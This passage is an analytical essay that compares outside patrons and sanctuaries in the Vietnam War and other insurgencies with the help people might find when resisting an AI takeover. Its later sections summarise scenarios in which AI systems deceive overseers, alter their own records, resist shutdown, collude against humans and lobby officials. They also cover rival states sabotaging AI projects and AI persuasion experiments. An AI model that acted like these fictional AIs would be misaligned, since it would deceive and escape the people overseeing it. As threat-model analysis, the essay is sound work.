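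With few enemy units to fight, the operation became a search for stores. The U.S. Army's *Cambodian Sweep* lists the following:

- more than 20,000 individual weapons, enough for about 74 North Vietnamese infantry battalions;
- more than 2,500 heavier weapons that needed a crew, enough for about 25 battalions;
- more than 15 million rounds of ammunition;
- 14 million pounds of rice, or 7,000 tons.

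The Commemoration lists only 700 tons of captured rice. This must be a mistake, because the allies had already taken 3,305 tons by 17 May. In the operation, 338 Americans and 638 South Vietnamese died. The allies claimed 11,350 enemy dead, but the CIA thought this figure was much too high.

### Whether it set Hanoi back by fifteen months

In his *Address to the Nation on the Cambodian Sanctuary Operation* (Nixon Foundation, 1970), delivered on 3 June, Nixon called the incursion "the most successful operation" of the war. The Pentagon estimated that it had set the North Vietnamese back by 15 months.

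The captured supplies do not support that number. In May 1970 the CIA guessed that everything the communists had stored in Cambodia would last their forces in the southern half of South Vietnam for 9 to 15 months. To set Hanoi back 15 months through lost supplies alone, the allies would have had to capture all of it, and the CIA's highest estimate would have had to be correct. By 25 May they had taken enough ammunition for about 154 days. They had first reported much more, but cut their count of large machine-gun rounds from 7.8 million to 2.6 million.

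Even the figure of 154 days may be too high, because the CIA calculated it from the same low estimate of communist needs that had misled it about the port. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, compared the captured ammunition with total enemy requirements and got 62 to 82 days. Kosem's files, which arrived later, also make the haul look smaller. They list about 222,000 individual weapons delivered through Sihanoukville, eleven times as many as the allies captured, though the communists had already issued many of them to troops.

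Laird also estimated that Hanoi could replace the weapons and ammunition it had lost by late May, about 1,300 tons, in 53 days, since the Laotian roads could carry about 25 tons a day in the rainy season. Kissinger warned Nixon that this was a guess. It did not account for the weight of packaging, which took up a third of each load, or the cargo that bombing would destroy.

If packaging made up a third of the load and bombing destroyed half of the rest, only 8.3 tons a day would have arrived, and replacement would have taken about 160 days. The allies roughly doubled their haul of weapons and rice after mid-May. If Hanoi therefore had to replace 2,600 tons, about 1,000 tons could have arrived between July and October. The roads could carry four times as much once the dry season began in November, so the remaining 1,600 tons would have taken about seven more weeks. Hanoi would then have made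 up its losses by late December, less than six months after the Americans left.

That calculation leaves out the supplies the troops were using in the meantime, which would lengthen the delay, and the depots in Laos, which would shorten it. The CIA thought that within a few months Hanoi could use those depots to replace much of what it had lost. By late 1970 Pentagon analysts had concluded that replacing the lost men and supplies had taken only about 75 days.

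A longer setback for Hanoi is more plausible if we count the loss of the port and the troops Hanoi had to send to fight in Cambodia. Kissinger later argued that the operation gave Saigon at least another year to prepare, and Hanoi did not launch its next major offensive until March 1972. But Hanoi had been planning a smaller, protracted war since 1969, and Lon Nol had closed the port before the incursion began. The Vietnam War Commemoration reports that most historians now regard the operation's success as largely an illusion. A minority still consider it a turning point and think Nixon should have made it larger and longer.

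### What happened to Cambodia

After losing the port, Hanoi sent its supplies through Laos and tried to keep the southern Laotian roads open during the rains. It also attacked towns along the Se Kong and Mekong rivers, apparently to open a water route to its Cambodian bases.

Vietnamese communist forces also took over much more of Cambodia. Their advance began before the incursion, though many accounts blame the incursion for driving them west. By 17 April they held three of Cambodia's seventeen provinces and were threatening five more, and they took the border towns of Snoul and Mimot before the main allied attack. Nixon blames Hanoi, which he says refused to negotiate with the new government and spread its forces out to link its bases. But South Vietnamese troops had already begun crossing the border in April, and the Menu bombing had been hitting the bases for a year. The coup best explains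 why the advance began, since it left Hanoi with a hostile government behind its bases. The incursion probably pushed Hanoi's forces farther and faster. They reoccupied the border regions within a month of the American withdrawal.

The Khmer Rouge gained most from the fighting. They had been a small rebel movement while Sihanouk ruled, but after the coup he joined forces with them and called on Cambodians to fight Lon Nol. Historians disagree about how much of their growth came from American bombing, Vietnamese military help or Sihanouk's name. All three operated at once, so their effects can't be separated by timing. Sihanouk's appeal and Vietnamese help both followed directly from the coup, while American bombing continued for another three years.

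Lon Nol's South Vietnamese allies also weakened him. He needed their troops, but General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, reported that stories of the troops' misconduct were common in Phnom Penh. Haig warned that hatred between Cambodians and Vietnamese could threaten the government's support, according to The Cambodia Daily's *New Nixon-Era Documents Tell of Cambodian Sideshow*.

In the United States, the incursion set off protests on more than 400 campuses. National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio, and police killed two at Jackson State College in Mississippi. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed cutting off money for American ground operations in Cambodia after June. The Senate agreed on 30 June, Nixon's own deadline, but the House of Representatives did not. In December Congress passed a revised version, which kept American ground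 troops and military advisers out of Cambodia but allowed the bombing to continue.

### What Sihanouk's consent had provided

Hanoi needed Cambodian consent more for the port than for the border camps. The docks, the depot at Kompong Speu and most of the road were in territory the Cambodian government controlled, so Lon Nol could close the route with an order, and the Vietnamese could not reopen it without conquering the coast. The camps were in remote country where the Vietnamese were stronger than the Cambodian army, so an order from Phnom Penh could not remove them.

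But Sihanouk's neutrality had also helped protect the camps, because American commanders could not send an army across the border without attacking a country that claimed to be neutral. Lon Nol approved the attack, and for two months the camps nearest the border were no longer a sanctuary.

The Cambodian bases became a sanctuary again after June 1970 because the United States would not send its army back. American politics now protected them, as Cambodia's government had before, but they were still open to air attack and South Vietnamese raids. The communists had also lost the use of Sihanoukville. Weapons that ships had once brought within a day's drive of the border now had to travel the length of southern Laos, which gave the allies a stronger reason to invade Laos in February 1971.

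## How much patrons and sanctuaries decide the outcome of insurgencies

In 1970 Hanoi lost the use of the port of Sihanoukville, and the last of the main force of Chinese engineers went home, but Hanoi still conquered South Vietnam five years later. It could clearly manage without some of its outside help, but it is harder to judge from one war whether it could have won without any, so researchers have compared Vietnam with other insurgencies.

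### Resolve, strategy and foreign help

The political scientist Andrew Mack gave patrons little part in his 1975 explanation of why great powers lose small wars. A great power in such a war is not fighting for its survival, so its voters and politicians can decide that winning is not worth what it takes. The weaker side has much more at stake and will accept far heavier losses. It can win without destroying the stronger army, by avoiding defeat until the government that sent the army gives up. The American reaction to the Tet Offensive fits this explanation well.

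Ivan Arreguín-Toft objects in *How the Weak Win Wars* that weak sides often lose even when they have everything at stake. He thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, targets the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side's resources usually decide the war if both sides choose the same kind of strategy, but if they choose different kinds, the weaker side can avoid the battles it would lose. In his data on wars between 1800 and 1998, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind, and the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used different kinds.

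Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, accepts that will and strategy matter, but in a passage that Shao and Zhang quote he calls them "hardly a guarantee of success". He argues that the weaker side may also need substantial foreign help to win. He returned to the subject in 2006 in "External Assistance: Enabler of Insurgent Success", an article in Parameters, the US Army War College's journal. Record describes the communist victory in South Vietnam as "a triumph of foreign help", although he does not think such help guarantees victory.

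The three explanations overlap. Guerrillas who avoid battle need somewhere to retreat, and even a determined army needs ammunition. Foreign help can also keep a war going long enough for the stronger side to tire of it.

### How often insurgents win with a patron

Connable and Libicki (2010), in RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, compared 89 insurgencies, the earliest beginning in China in 1934. They started from an existing list of civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people, added some recent conflicts, and removed 51 cases, many of which were closer to coups or brief uprisings than to insurgencies. RAND analysts then judged how each war ended and what help the insurgents received.

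Insurgents won 26 of the wars and governments won 28. Another 19 had mixed results, such as a negotiated settlement, and 16 were unfinished. The table covers the 73 finished wars, sorted first by support and then by sanctuary, with percentages calculated from the study's counts.

| Outside help for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Mixed result | Government won | Share insurgents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
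| State support that lasted | 19 | 5 | 3 | 70% |
| State support that ended during the war | 2 | 7 | 8 | 12% |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| No outside support | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6% |
| Sanctuary in a willing country | 20 | 10 | 12 | 48% |
| Sanctuary in an unwilling country | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14% |

Elsewhere the study credits unsupported insurgents with three wins in 18 wars, but only the counts in the table add up to its totals.

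Insurgents who lost their patron did little better than those who had never had one. Sanctuary also seems to have helped less when the host was too weak to expel the insurgents than when it was willing to shelter them. Connable and Libicki suspect that a willing host matters mostly because it tends to give other help too. Laos was a weak host rather than a willing one, but Soviet and Chinese supplies made up for the lack of help from its government.

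Connable and Libicki also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Only state support and the insurgents' use of terrorism were statistically significant, and terrorism was associated with government victories. Sanctuary fell just short of significance. But they scored support as 2 if it lasted, 1 if there had never been any and 0 if it ended, which assumes that losing a patron is worse than never having one. Patrons often abandon a losing side, so this scoring probably exaggerates the effect of support.

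The study is also not fully independent evidence about Vietnam, because five of its 89 insurgencies were connected with the wars there.

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (Paul et al., 2013) studied all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010 and used 59 of them for its main analysis. Governments had substantially reduced the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning their supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary, in all 28 of the wars they won and in only two of the 31 they lost. In 14 wars the government cut this support although the insurgents remained popular, and it won 12 of them.

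The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Tangible support is a poor measure of foreign help because much of it comes from local people. Also, an insurgency that cannot replace its men and weapons is close to defeat by definition.

The main analysis leaves out wars against colonial rule, including the Viet Minh's, because Paul and colleagues thought the general end of colonialism had decided them. Mack's explanation should work especially well for these wars, since the colonial power could go home. Even without them, the study gives some support to his emphasis on resolve, because the insurgents won all 17 wars in which the government or its forces lacked commitment.

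*External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014), a review, argues that foreign help is usually decisive and says most earlier researchers also found it critical. But the Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016) reports an analysis of 89 cases in which the level of outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success.

The disagreement may come partly from what each side measured. The largest gap in Connable and Libicki's table is between support that lasted and support that stopped, and measuring only the level of support could miss that difference. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, received aid from at least a dozen governments, including China, Egypt, South Africa and the United States. Connable and Libicki found that its sponsors never fully committed and tended to leave, and UNITA lost. Its main rival had received Soviet tanks and thousands of Cuban troops in the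 mid-1970s.

The political scientist Idean Salehyan, who studied foreign bases separately from other help, found that more than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 had used territory outside their own country, and that wars lasted longer when they did. A longer war doesn't mean the rebels win, but if Mack is right, the weaker side needs time more than anything else when it fights a foreign army.

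### When patrons choose their clients

Patrons choose which insurgencies to aid, and their choices can make aid look more or less useful than it is. Suppose there are 100 insurgencies. Fifty are strong and each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and fifty are weak and each have a 10 percent chance. Suppose foreign aid has no effect.

Aid can appear to help insurgents win even if it has no effect, because patrons may prefer to back likely winners. In a hypothetical set of 100 insurgencies, 50 strong groups each have a 50 percent chance of winning and 50 weak groups each have a 10 percent chance, with or without aid. If patrons back 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the weak ones, the backed groups should win 20 + 1 = 21 of their 50 wars, or 42 percent. The others should win 5 + 4 = 9 of their 50, or 18 percent. The aid would appear to raise the chance of victory by 24 percentage points.

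Patrons may choose to aid groups that are likely to lose. Suppose that, without aid, 50 strong groups each have a 50% chance of winning and 50 weak groups each have a 10% chance. Patrons back 10 of the strong groups and 40 of the weak ones, and their aid raises each group's chance by 20 percentage points. The backed groups should win 7 + 12 = 19 wars, and the unbacked groups 20 + 1 = 21. Aid would appear slightly harmful even though it improved the chances of every group that received it.

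Both biases probably occur. Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham found that moderately strong rebels were the most likely to receive foreign support. Very weak groups are a poor investment, while very strong ones have less reason to accept a patron's conditions.

Better evidence comes from cases in which help began or ended for reasons unrelated to how the insurgents were doing. The Viet Minh gained a patron because Mao won the Chinese civil war, and their first major victory came within nine months of China recognizing them. They were already building larger units, but they could hardly have armed and trained them so quickly without its help. In Greece, the insurgents lost outside help instead.

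### The Greek communists lose Yugoslavia

The Greek communists took up arms against their government again after the Second World War. Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania gave them weapons, training and refuge. In late 1947 the communists began trying to hold positions in the mountains instead of relying on guerrilla attacks. Government troops attacked these positions throughout 1948 and captured some of them, but the communists withdrew across the border, reorganised and came back.

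With substantial American help, the Greek army grew from about 90,000 men in 1946 to nearly 200,000 in 1949. A new commander made it much more effective. By the early summer of 1949 the communists, with about 20,000 regular troops, were on the defensive. In July the Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito, closed the border to them because their party had sided with Moscow in its quarrel with him. The remaining fighters retreated to Albania, which could not supply them adequately, and the war was over by the end of the year.

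Connable and Libicki attribute the Greek communists' defeat to the loss of Yugoslav support, improvements in the government's army and the communists' decision to fight that army conventionally. The army was already winning when Yugoslavia closed the border, so the closure alone cannot explain the defeat. But in 1948 the communists had repeatedly recovered from battlefield defeats by crossing that border, which they could no longer do after July 1949.

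Giap made a similar mistake in the Red River Delta in 1951, but he could withdraw towards a friendly China and rebuild. When their patrons quarrelled, the Greek communists sided with Moscow and lost the neighbour through which most of their supplies came, while Hanoi refused to choose between Moscow and Beijing throughout its war with the Americans.

### Castro's victory in Cuba

Fidel Castro overthrew the Cuban president, Fulgencio Batista, without the backing of a great power. In late June 1958 Batista sent his army on a final offensive against the rebels. He had 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers, and Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters. By early July the rebels had inflicted several well-publicised defeats on demoralised army columns. Other opposition groups accepted Castro's leadership, and soldiers deserted or changed sides. A rebel counteroffensive at the end of the summer set off more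 desertions, and by the end of the year Batista had lost.

Castro did not need tanks or a large flow of ammunition because Batista's army fell apart. Outside powers still affected the result, since the United States had withdrawn its support from Batista that March. Che Guevara, one of Castro's commanders, later recommended small mobile bands that did not rely on foreign sponsors or fixed bases. Connable and Libicki conclude that his theories worked in Cuba but nowhere else.

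Cuba shows that insurgents do not always need a patron, but it is a poor guide to what Hanoi could have done without one, because the American army was not going to desert to the Vietnamese communists.

### What Hanoi needed at each stage

*Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, distinguishes outside help that keeps an insurgency alive when the government attacks hard or the public turns away from help that is useful but contributes far less to success. What Hanoi needed to survive also changed as the war grew.

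The guerrilla war of the early 1960s needed the least outside aid, since the insurgents lived mainly on local food and could capture some weapons. Fewer Chinese rifles would have slowed their growth but probably would not have ended the insurgency. They did need North Vietnam, which sent them leaders, trained men and supplies. For the insurgents, Hanoi was itself a patron, and it could have continued to support them without Moscow and Beijing, though with far fewer resources.

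After American divisions arrived in 1965, the communists needed a steady supply of ammunition and modern infantry weapons. The tonnage was small, but North Vietnam's industry could not have produced much of it. Without imports, the communists would have had to fight less often. They could perhaps have survived that way for years, as the Viet Minh had before 1950.

But resolve alone might not have made the Americans leave. Mack's explanation requires the war to become too great a burden for the stronger side, and imported weapons caused much of that burden. If Hanoi's forces had fought only occasional small battles, fewer Americans would have died, and the United States might have kept advisers and a modest force in the South for a long time. The attacks of 1968 that broke American support for the war relied heavily on foreign rifles, rockets and ammunition, though not yet on large numbers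 of tanks.

Hanoi's air defences depended almost entirely on foreign help. Without it, American bombers could have attacked with fewer escorts and from safer heights. Many more North Vietnamese would probably have died, and the railways and ports would have been harder to keep open. It is less certain that the bombing would then have forced Hanoi to stop fighting. The forces in the South needed few supplies, and Hanoi's leaders continued the war even after enormous losses in the 1972 offensive. Imported food, fuel and trucks may have done more than missiles to keep the North's army and economy going.

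Hanoi could not have mounted its offensives of 1972 and 1975 without foreign equipment. It captured large stocks from South Vietnam in 1975, but only after its own armoured units had begun advancing. Soviet and Chinese aid was therefore necessary for the way Hanoi won.

All this assumes that the Americans would still have stayed out of the North. If China had not threatened to intervene, an American army might have taken Hanoi and driven the party's leaders back to the mountains where they had spent the late 1940s.

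Connable and Libicki agree with Record that, without Soviet and Chinese aid, North Vietnam could at best have kept up an insurgency, perhaps a low-level one. That is probably right for as long as the United States kept supporting Saigon, but it is less convincing for the period after an American withdrawal.

### Saigon's patron

South Vietnam's army had learned to fight with American quantities of fuel and ammunition, so the aid cuts hurt it badly. By late 1974 a fifth of its air force was grounded for lack of fuel and spare parts. Artillery crews had a ration of three shells per gun, and infantrymen had 85 rounds a day.

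Connable and Libicki think South Vietnam would have lasted only a few more years even if the aid had continued. For comparison, Afghanistan's communist government survived on Soviet money and weapons for more than two years after Soviet troops withdrew. South Vietnam survived for 25 months after the last American troops left, though its aid was shrinking and it faced a much more heavily armed enemy.

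Across Connable and Libicki's finished cases, governments with direct foreign military support won 4 of 17 wars, compared with 22 of 48 for governments with no significant intervention on their side. Foreign troops may not have caused the losses, because governments usually ask for them when they are already in trouble. In Paul's summary of the later RAND study, The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), governments with outside forces did better, winning 14 of 28 wars. But they won no more often than other governments, and they still needed committed leaders and soldiers of their own.

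A fair test of how much Hanoi depended on its patrons would also take away South Vietnam's. South Vietnam would have lost the American money it had relied on from its first years. North Vietnam would have had no missiles or tanks, but would also have faced no B-52s or American divisions. Hanoi would probably have won such a war, perhaps in the mid-1960s.

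## Whether people resisting an AI takeover could have an outside patron

Hanoi could have patrons because the United States controlled neither China nor the Soviet Union. The help available to people resisting an AI takeover would likewise depend on how much of the world the AI controlled. One AI might control a single company or country, rival AIs might each control a bloc of countries, or one AI might dominate the whole world.

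Both sides rely mostly on argument, some of it presented as fiction. The evidence comes from how states behaved in earlier conflicts and from experiments on how well AI systems persuade people.

### What a patron would need

A patron needs capability close to the adversary's, or its weapons and threats will make little difference. Helping is expensive and dangerous, so the patron also needs its own reason to want the adversary to fail. Finally, the adversary must not control the patron's computers, weapons or leaders. China and the Soviet Union together met all three conditions when the adversary was the United States.

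A patron might struggle to be both capable enough to help against an AI and free from capture by one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes a robot economy that could double in about a year, while today's human economy takes about twenty. If a patron started level with such an adversary and grew at the human rate, the adversary's economy would be about seven times the patron's after three years. To keep up, the patron would have to let AI run its factories and weapons, and would then depend on that AI's loyalty.

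### An AI that controls one country

An AI takeover would be most like Vietnam if the AI seized only one country. Every other government would still be outside its control. Some would have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and all would have reason to fear that they were next.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain why governments might act. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control. If it keeps control, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may destroy them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to escalate in roughly five steps:

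1. They spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly degrade the AI's training or make its chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons.
4. They attack the same targets physically, for example with missiles.
5. They attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The plan is mainly about preventing a takeover. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that once a powerful AI is loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". They say it might copy itself to scattered data centres, which would leave a patron with no single target. Foreign help would be most useful while the AI still depended on a few large sites. Destroying those sites would probably help a resistance more than sending it weapons.

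The AI could also threaten the patron. Just as China's army discouraged the Americans from invading North Vietnam, an AI that controlled a nuclear-armed country could discourage outsiders from helping the resistance. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) suggests that a group of AIs with its own base might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

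The rule that applied to Johnson also applies here. Suppose a government would gain 100 units by helping the resistance and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war with the AI. It should hold back if it puts the chance of war above 10 percent. But if the government believes that the AI will conquer it anyway, stopping the AI might be worth 900 units, and the government should help unless it puts the chance of war above 90 percent. The decision therefore depends largely on how sure governments are that the AI will conquer them next, and Karnofsky expects the threat to look ambiguous for some time.

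History suggests that states are readier to sabotage a dangerous project secretly than to attack it openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not attack. They also cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports some forms of deterrence but doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. It also warns that if developers made their projects very hard to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

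Foreign governments might also find no resistance to help. In *AI 2027*, the American AI, Agent-5, gains power by advising officials and lobbying rather than by staging a coup, so the government it has captured still looks like a normal one. After a leak in October 2027 about an earlier version, European leaders, India, Russia and China call for a pause. China's leader later offers large concessions, which Washington refuses. December is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The Viet Minh won their first major victory about nine months after China recognised them, but a patron in this story would have less than three months to act.

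### Rival AIs that control different blocs

If rival AIs controlled different blocs, people living under one might ask another for help. The second AI would be able to help, and it might want to weaken its rival, much as the Soviet Union and China wanted to weaken the United States. But the AIs might prefer to reach a settlement with each other.

Suppose AIs A and B are competing for resources worth 100 units. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 units in the fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better by agreeing to split the resources 60 to 40.

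Now suppose B arms people in A's territory, which raises B's chance of winning to 45 percent. B can then expect 35 units from a war, so it can demand a better settlement. Once B gets that settlement, it has no further use for the resistance, so people could lose their patron because their resistance had been effective.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine such a settlement. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. The next year they propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. It actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

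The gradual replacement makes the deal hard to break. If one side cheats when the process is 30 percent complete, it has to fight all of its rival's infrastructure as well as the part of its own that already runs on the new AI.

*AI 2027 Response* questions whether two rival AIs could settle their conflict by building a common successor with both their values. An AI's values may be so bound up with the rest of the system that nobody could extract them and pass them on in a reasonable time. The two AIs might instead fight, or agree to let chance decide which of them is eliminated. A human resistance might remain useful to one side in a long war, but leaving the outcome to chance would do nothing for people.

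Some people hope to prevent such settlements by rewarding AIs for acting against one another and cooperating with people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects this idea, but having more rivals might still make a general settlement harder. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a future in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance. It adds that they might keep copying themselves until they reached the limits of their resources, which would leave them little to spare for human clients.

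History does not settle whether rival AIs would bargain with each other or one would back the human resistance. China and the Soviet Union pressed the Viet Minh to accept a divided country at Geneva in 1954, and European powers divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting against one another. But Moscow and Beijing kept arming Hanoi while improving relations with Nixon. These states could not have merged into one, as Agent-5 and its rival do, so AIs might find a lasting bargain easier.

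Another story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes an AI that takes people's side. The US government uses one American company's AI, Elara-3, to test another's, Agent-4. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so scientists cannot be sure which AI to believe. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

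By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's leading AI. Agent-4 later publishes the files needed to run it and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers them technology to keep up with the United States. In this story, Agent-4 wins over governments that a human resistance might have wanted as patrons.

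### One AI that dominates the world

If one AI dominated the world, any remaining government or AI would be far too weak to oppose it. Anyone resisting would need a patron that had somehow kept its strength hidden.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could reach this position even if they were no more capable than people. He assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money to run more copies.

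Karnofsky also answered the objection that if many companies and governments had AI, they would keep one another in check. He replied that if all the AIs worked together against people, it would not matter who owned them. A patron's own AI would then be on the enemy's side. But this argument assumes that AIs would coordinate against humanity, and gives little reason to think they would.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with methods remotely like today's would cause human extinction. Extinction would leave neither a resistance nor a human patron to support it.

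Critics mostly reply that this outcome is avoidable. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction but thinks people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* claims more narrowly that one could be built safely, though this is not particularly likely by default. If either is right, people may never need a patron, but neither explains where they would find one if a hostile AI did take over.

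In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that individuals need AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo objects that in the story's worse ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. He adds that a few academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 might sabotage their work. Lifland replies that it may matter more whether people can tell which AIs are trustworthy. The scientists who could not choose between Elara-3 and Agent-4 had this problem.

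Kokotajlo's objection is convincing for a fast takeover. A loyal AI could be a patron only if people had built and tested it beforehand and it had enough computing power of its own.

### Whether an AI could talk a patron out of helping

An AI might not need to defeat a patron if it could persuade the patron's leaders to stay out, and experiments give some idea of how persuasive it might be.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in typed conversations that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for hours, and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared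 with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. When the AI systems had to write as slowly and briefly as debaters who had trained against them, they were no longer more persuasive than those debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler method. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. Some had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when there was a natural opening in conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

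| What the researchers measured | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg: agreement with a policy, right after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Hackenburg: the same, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Hackenburg: share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Velez: support for basic income after one open conversation | 21 points | not tested |
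| Velez: the same after eight weeks of secret persuasion | 1 point | not tested |

The two studies' points measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable. Chance could also explain the 1-point effect, although a more sensitive measure of attitudes showed a very small change.

Secret persuasion failed partly because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of the people in that group. But this explains only some of the difference between secret and open persuasion. The average effect of secret persuasion on the sensitive measure was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from the 60 percent who saw the subject mentioned, the effect on them was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, six times as large, so passing remarks were much weaker than a direct argument.

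A president deciding whether to help a foreign resistance would raise the subject herself and might discuss it with an AI adviser for hours. The open conversations are therefore the better guide to what might happen, especially if the hostile AI had taken control of the adviser or made a deal with it. In *AI 2027*, most officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. It succeeds through ordinary lobbying done very well, so the story doesn't require that it can convince anyone of anything.

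Still, neither experiment tested political leaders or decisions about a country's survival. Governments have staff who can check an AI's claims, and they can cut off a foreign AI's access. The effects in Hackenburg's study also faded, but this is less reassuring because an AI adviser could repeat its arguments and might need to delay a decision by only a few weeks. If a government had clear evidence that it was about to be conquered, persuasion alone probably would not stop it from acting. Persuasion could work much better early in a takeover, when the evidence was still unclear and help would be most useful.

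### What a patron AI would want in return

A patron AI would probably ask for whatever it could not easily get alone. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 wants computing power, allies and access to countries' infrastructure and weapons. People could also work for an AI, or buy property and rent servers on its behalf. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to recruit people for such work too, partly by promising them better treatment after a takeover, so a resistance would have trouble telling a patron's offer from an enemy's.

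Human help would also lose value quickly. In *AI 2027*, people help build the first robot factories in 2028, but by late 2029 human workers are obsolete in all but a few industries. A resistance would therefore get its best terms from a patron early, perhaps before most people believed they needed one.

People and an AI that fought for them could not easily trust each other to keep a bargain. People might shut the AI down once the enemy was beaten, and an AI that expected this would have reason to seize control first. If the AI won the war, it would also be the strongest power left and could ignore its promises. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's story, one reader describes a separate AI that enforces a treaty and property rights with robotic police, but people would then have to trust that AI.

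Hanoi could defy one patron because it had another, but people whose only patron was a single AI would have no one else to ask for help. If that AI turned against them after defeating their enemy, they would probably have nothing like the army and the Soviet alliance that Vietnam had when China invaded.

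## Whether people resisting an AI takeover could have a sanctuary

Hanoi's forces survived their worst defeats by withdrawing to places where their enemies could not or would not follow. Many of these refuges depended on both concealment and the enemy's restraint. In Laos, the forest hid depots from American aircraft, and the United States kept its divisions out.

Both kinds of protection might be weaker for people resisting an AI. Better sensors and more machines to search with would make hiding harder, and an AI would lack some of the reasons American presidents had for holding back.

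### Why an AI might hold back

The United States had signed the agreement that made Laos neutral, and breaking it openly would have damaged it politically. An AI that ruled through a human government would face a similar problem, because officials, soldiers and judges might refuse an illegal order. Once its own machines could enforce its orders, the law would restrain the AI only if obeying the law was one of its aims.

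An AI that no longer answered to a government would have no voters who could turn against the war, and its destroyed robots would leave no grieving families. A resistance therefore could not count on outlasting it the way North Vietnam outlasted the United States.

An AI would most plausibly share Johnson's fear of a third power. If it controlled only one country, it might not attack a refuge across the border, for fear of starting a nuclear war. It would fear that war less if it had copies of itself on other continents, and more if it depended on a few large data centres. But in a worldwide takeover there would be no third power to fear.

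An AI that still needed human workers would have reason to keep most people alive, but this would protect the workers more than it would protect the resistance. The AI might even attack a refuge sooner if workers kept leaving to join the resistance there.

The AI might also ignore people too few to matter. Suppose searching a mountain range would use 50 units of the AI's resources, and the people hiding there have a 1 percent chance of destroying 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units, so the AI should leave them alone. If they begin raiding and the chance rises to 10 percent, the expected loss is 100 units and the search becomes worthwhile. This kind of sanctuary could be enough for people who only wanted to survive, but a resistance needs somewhere to fight from, and fighting would lead the AI to search for them.

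### Islands, bunkers and remote country

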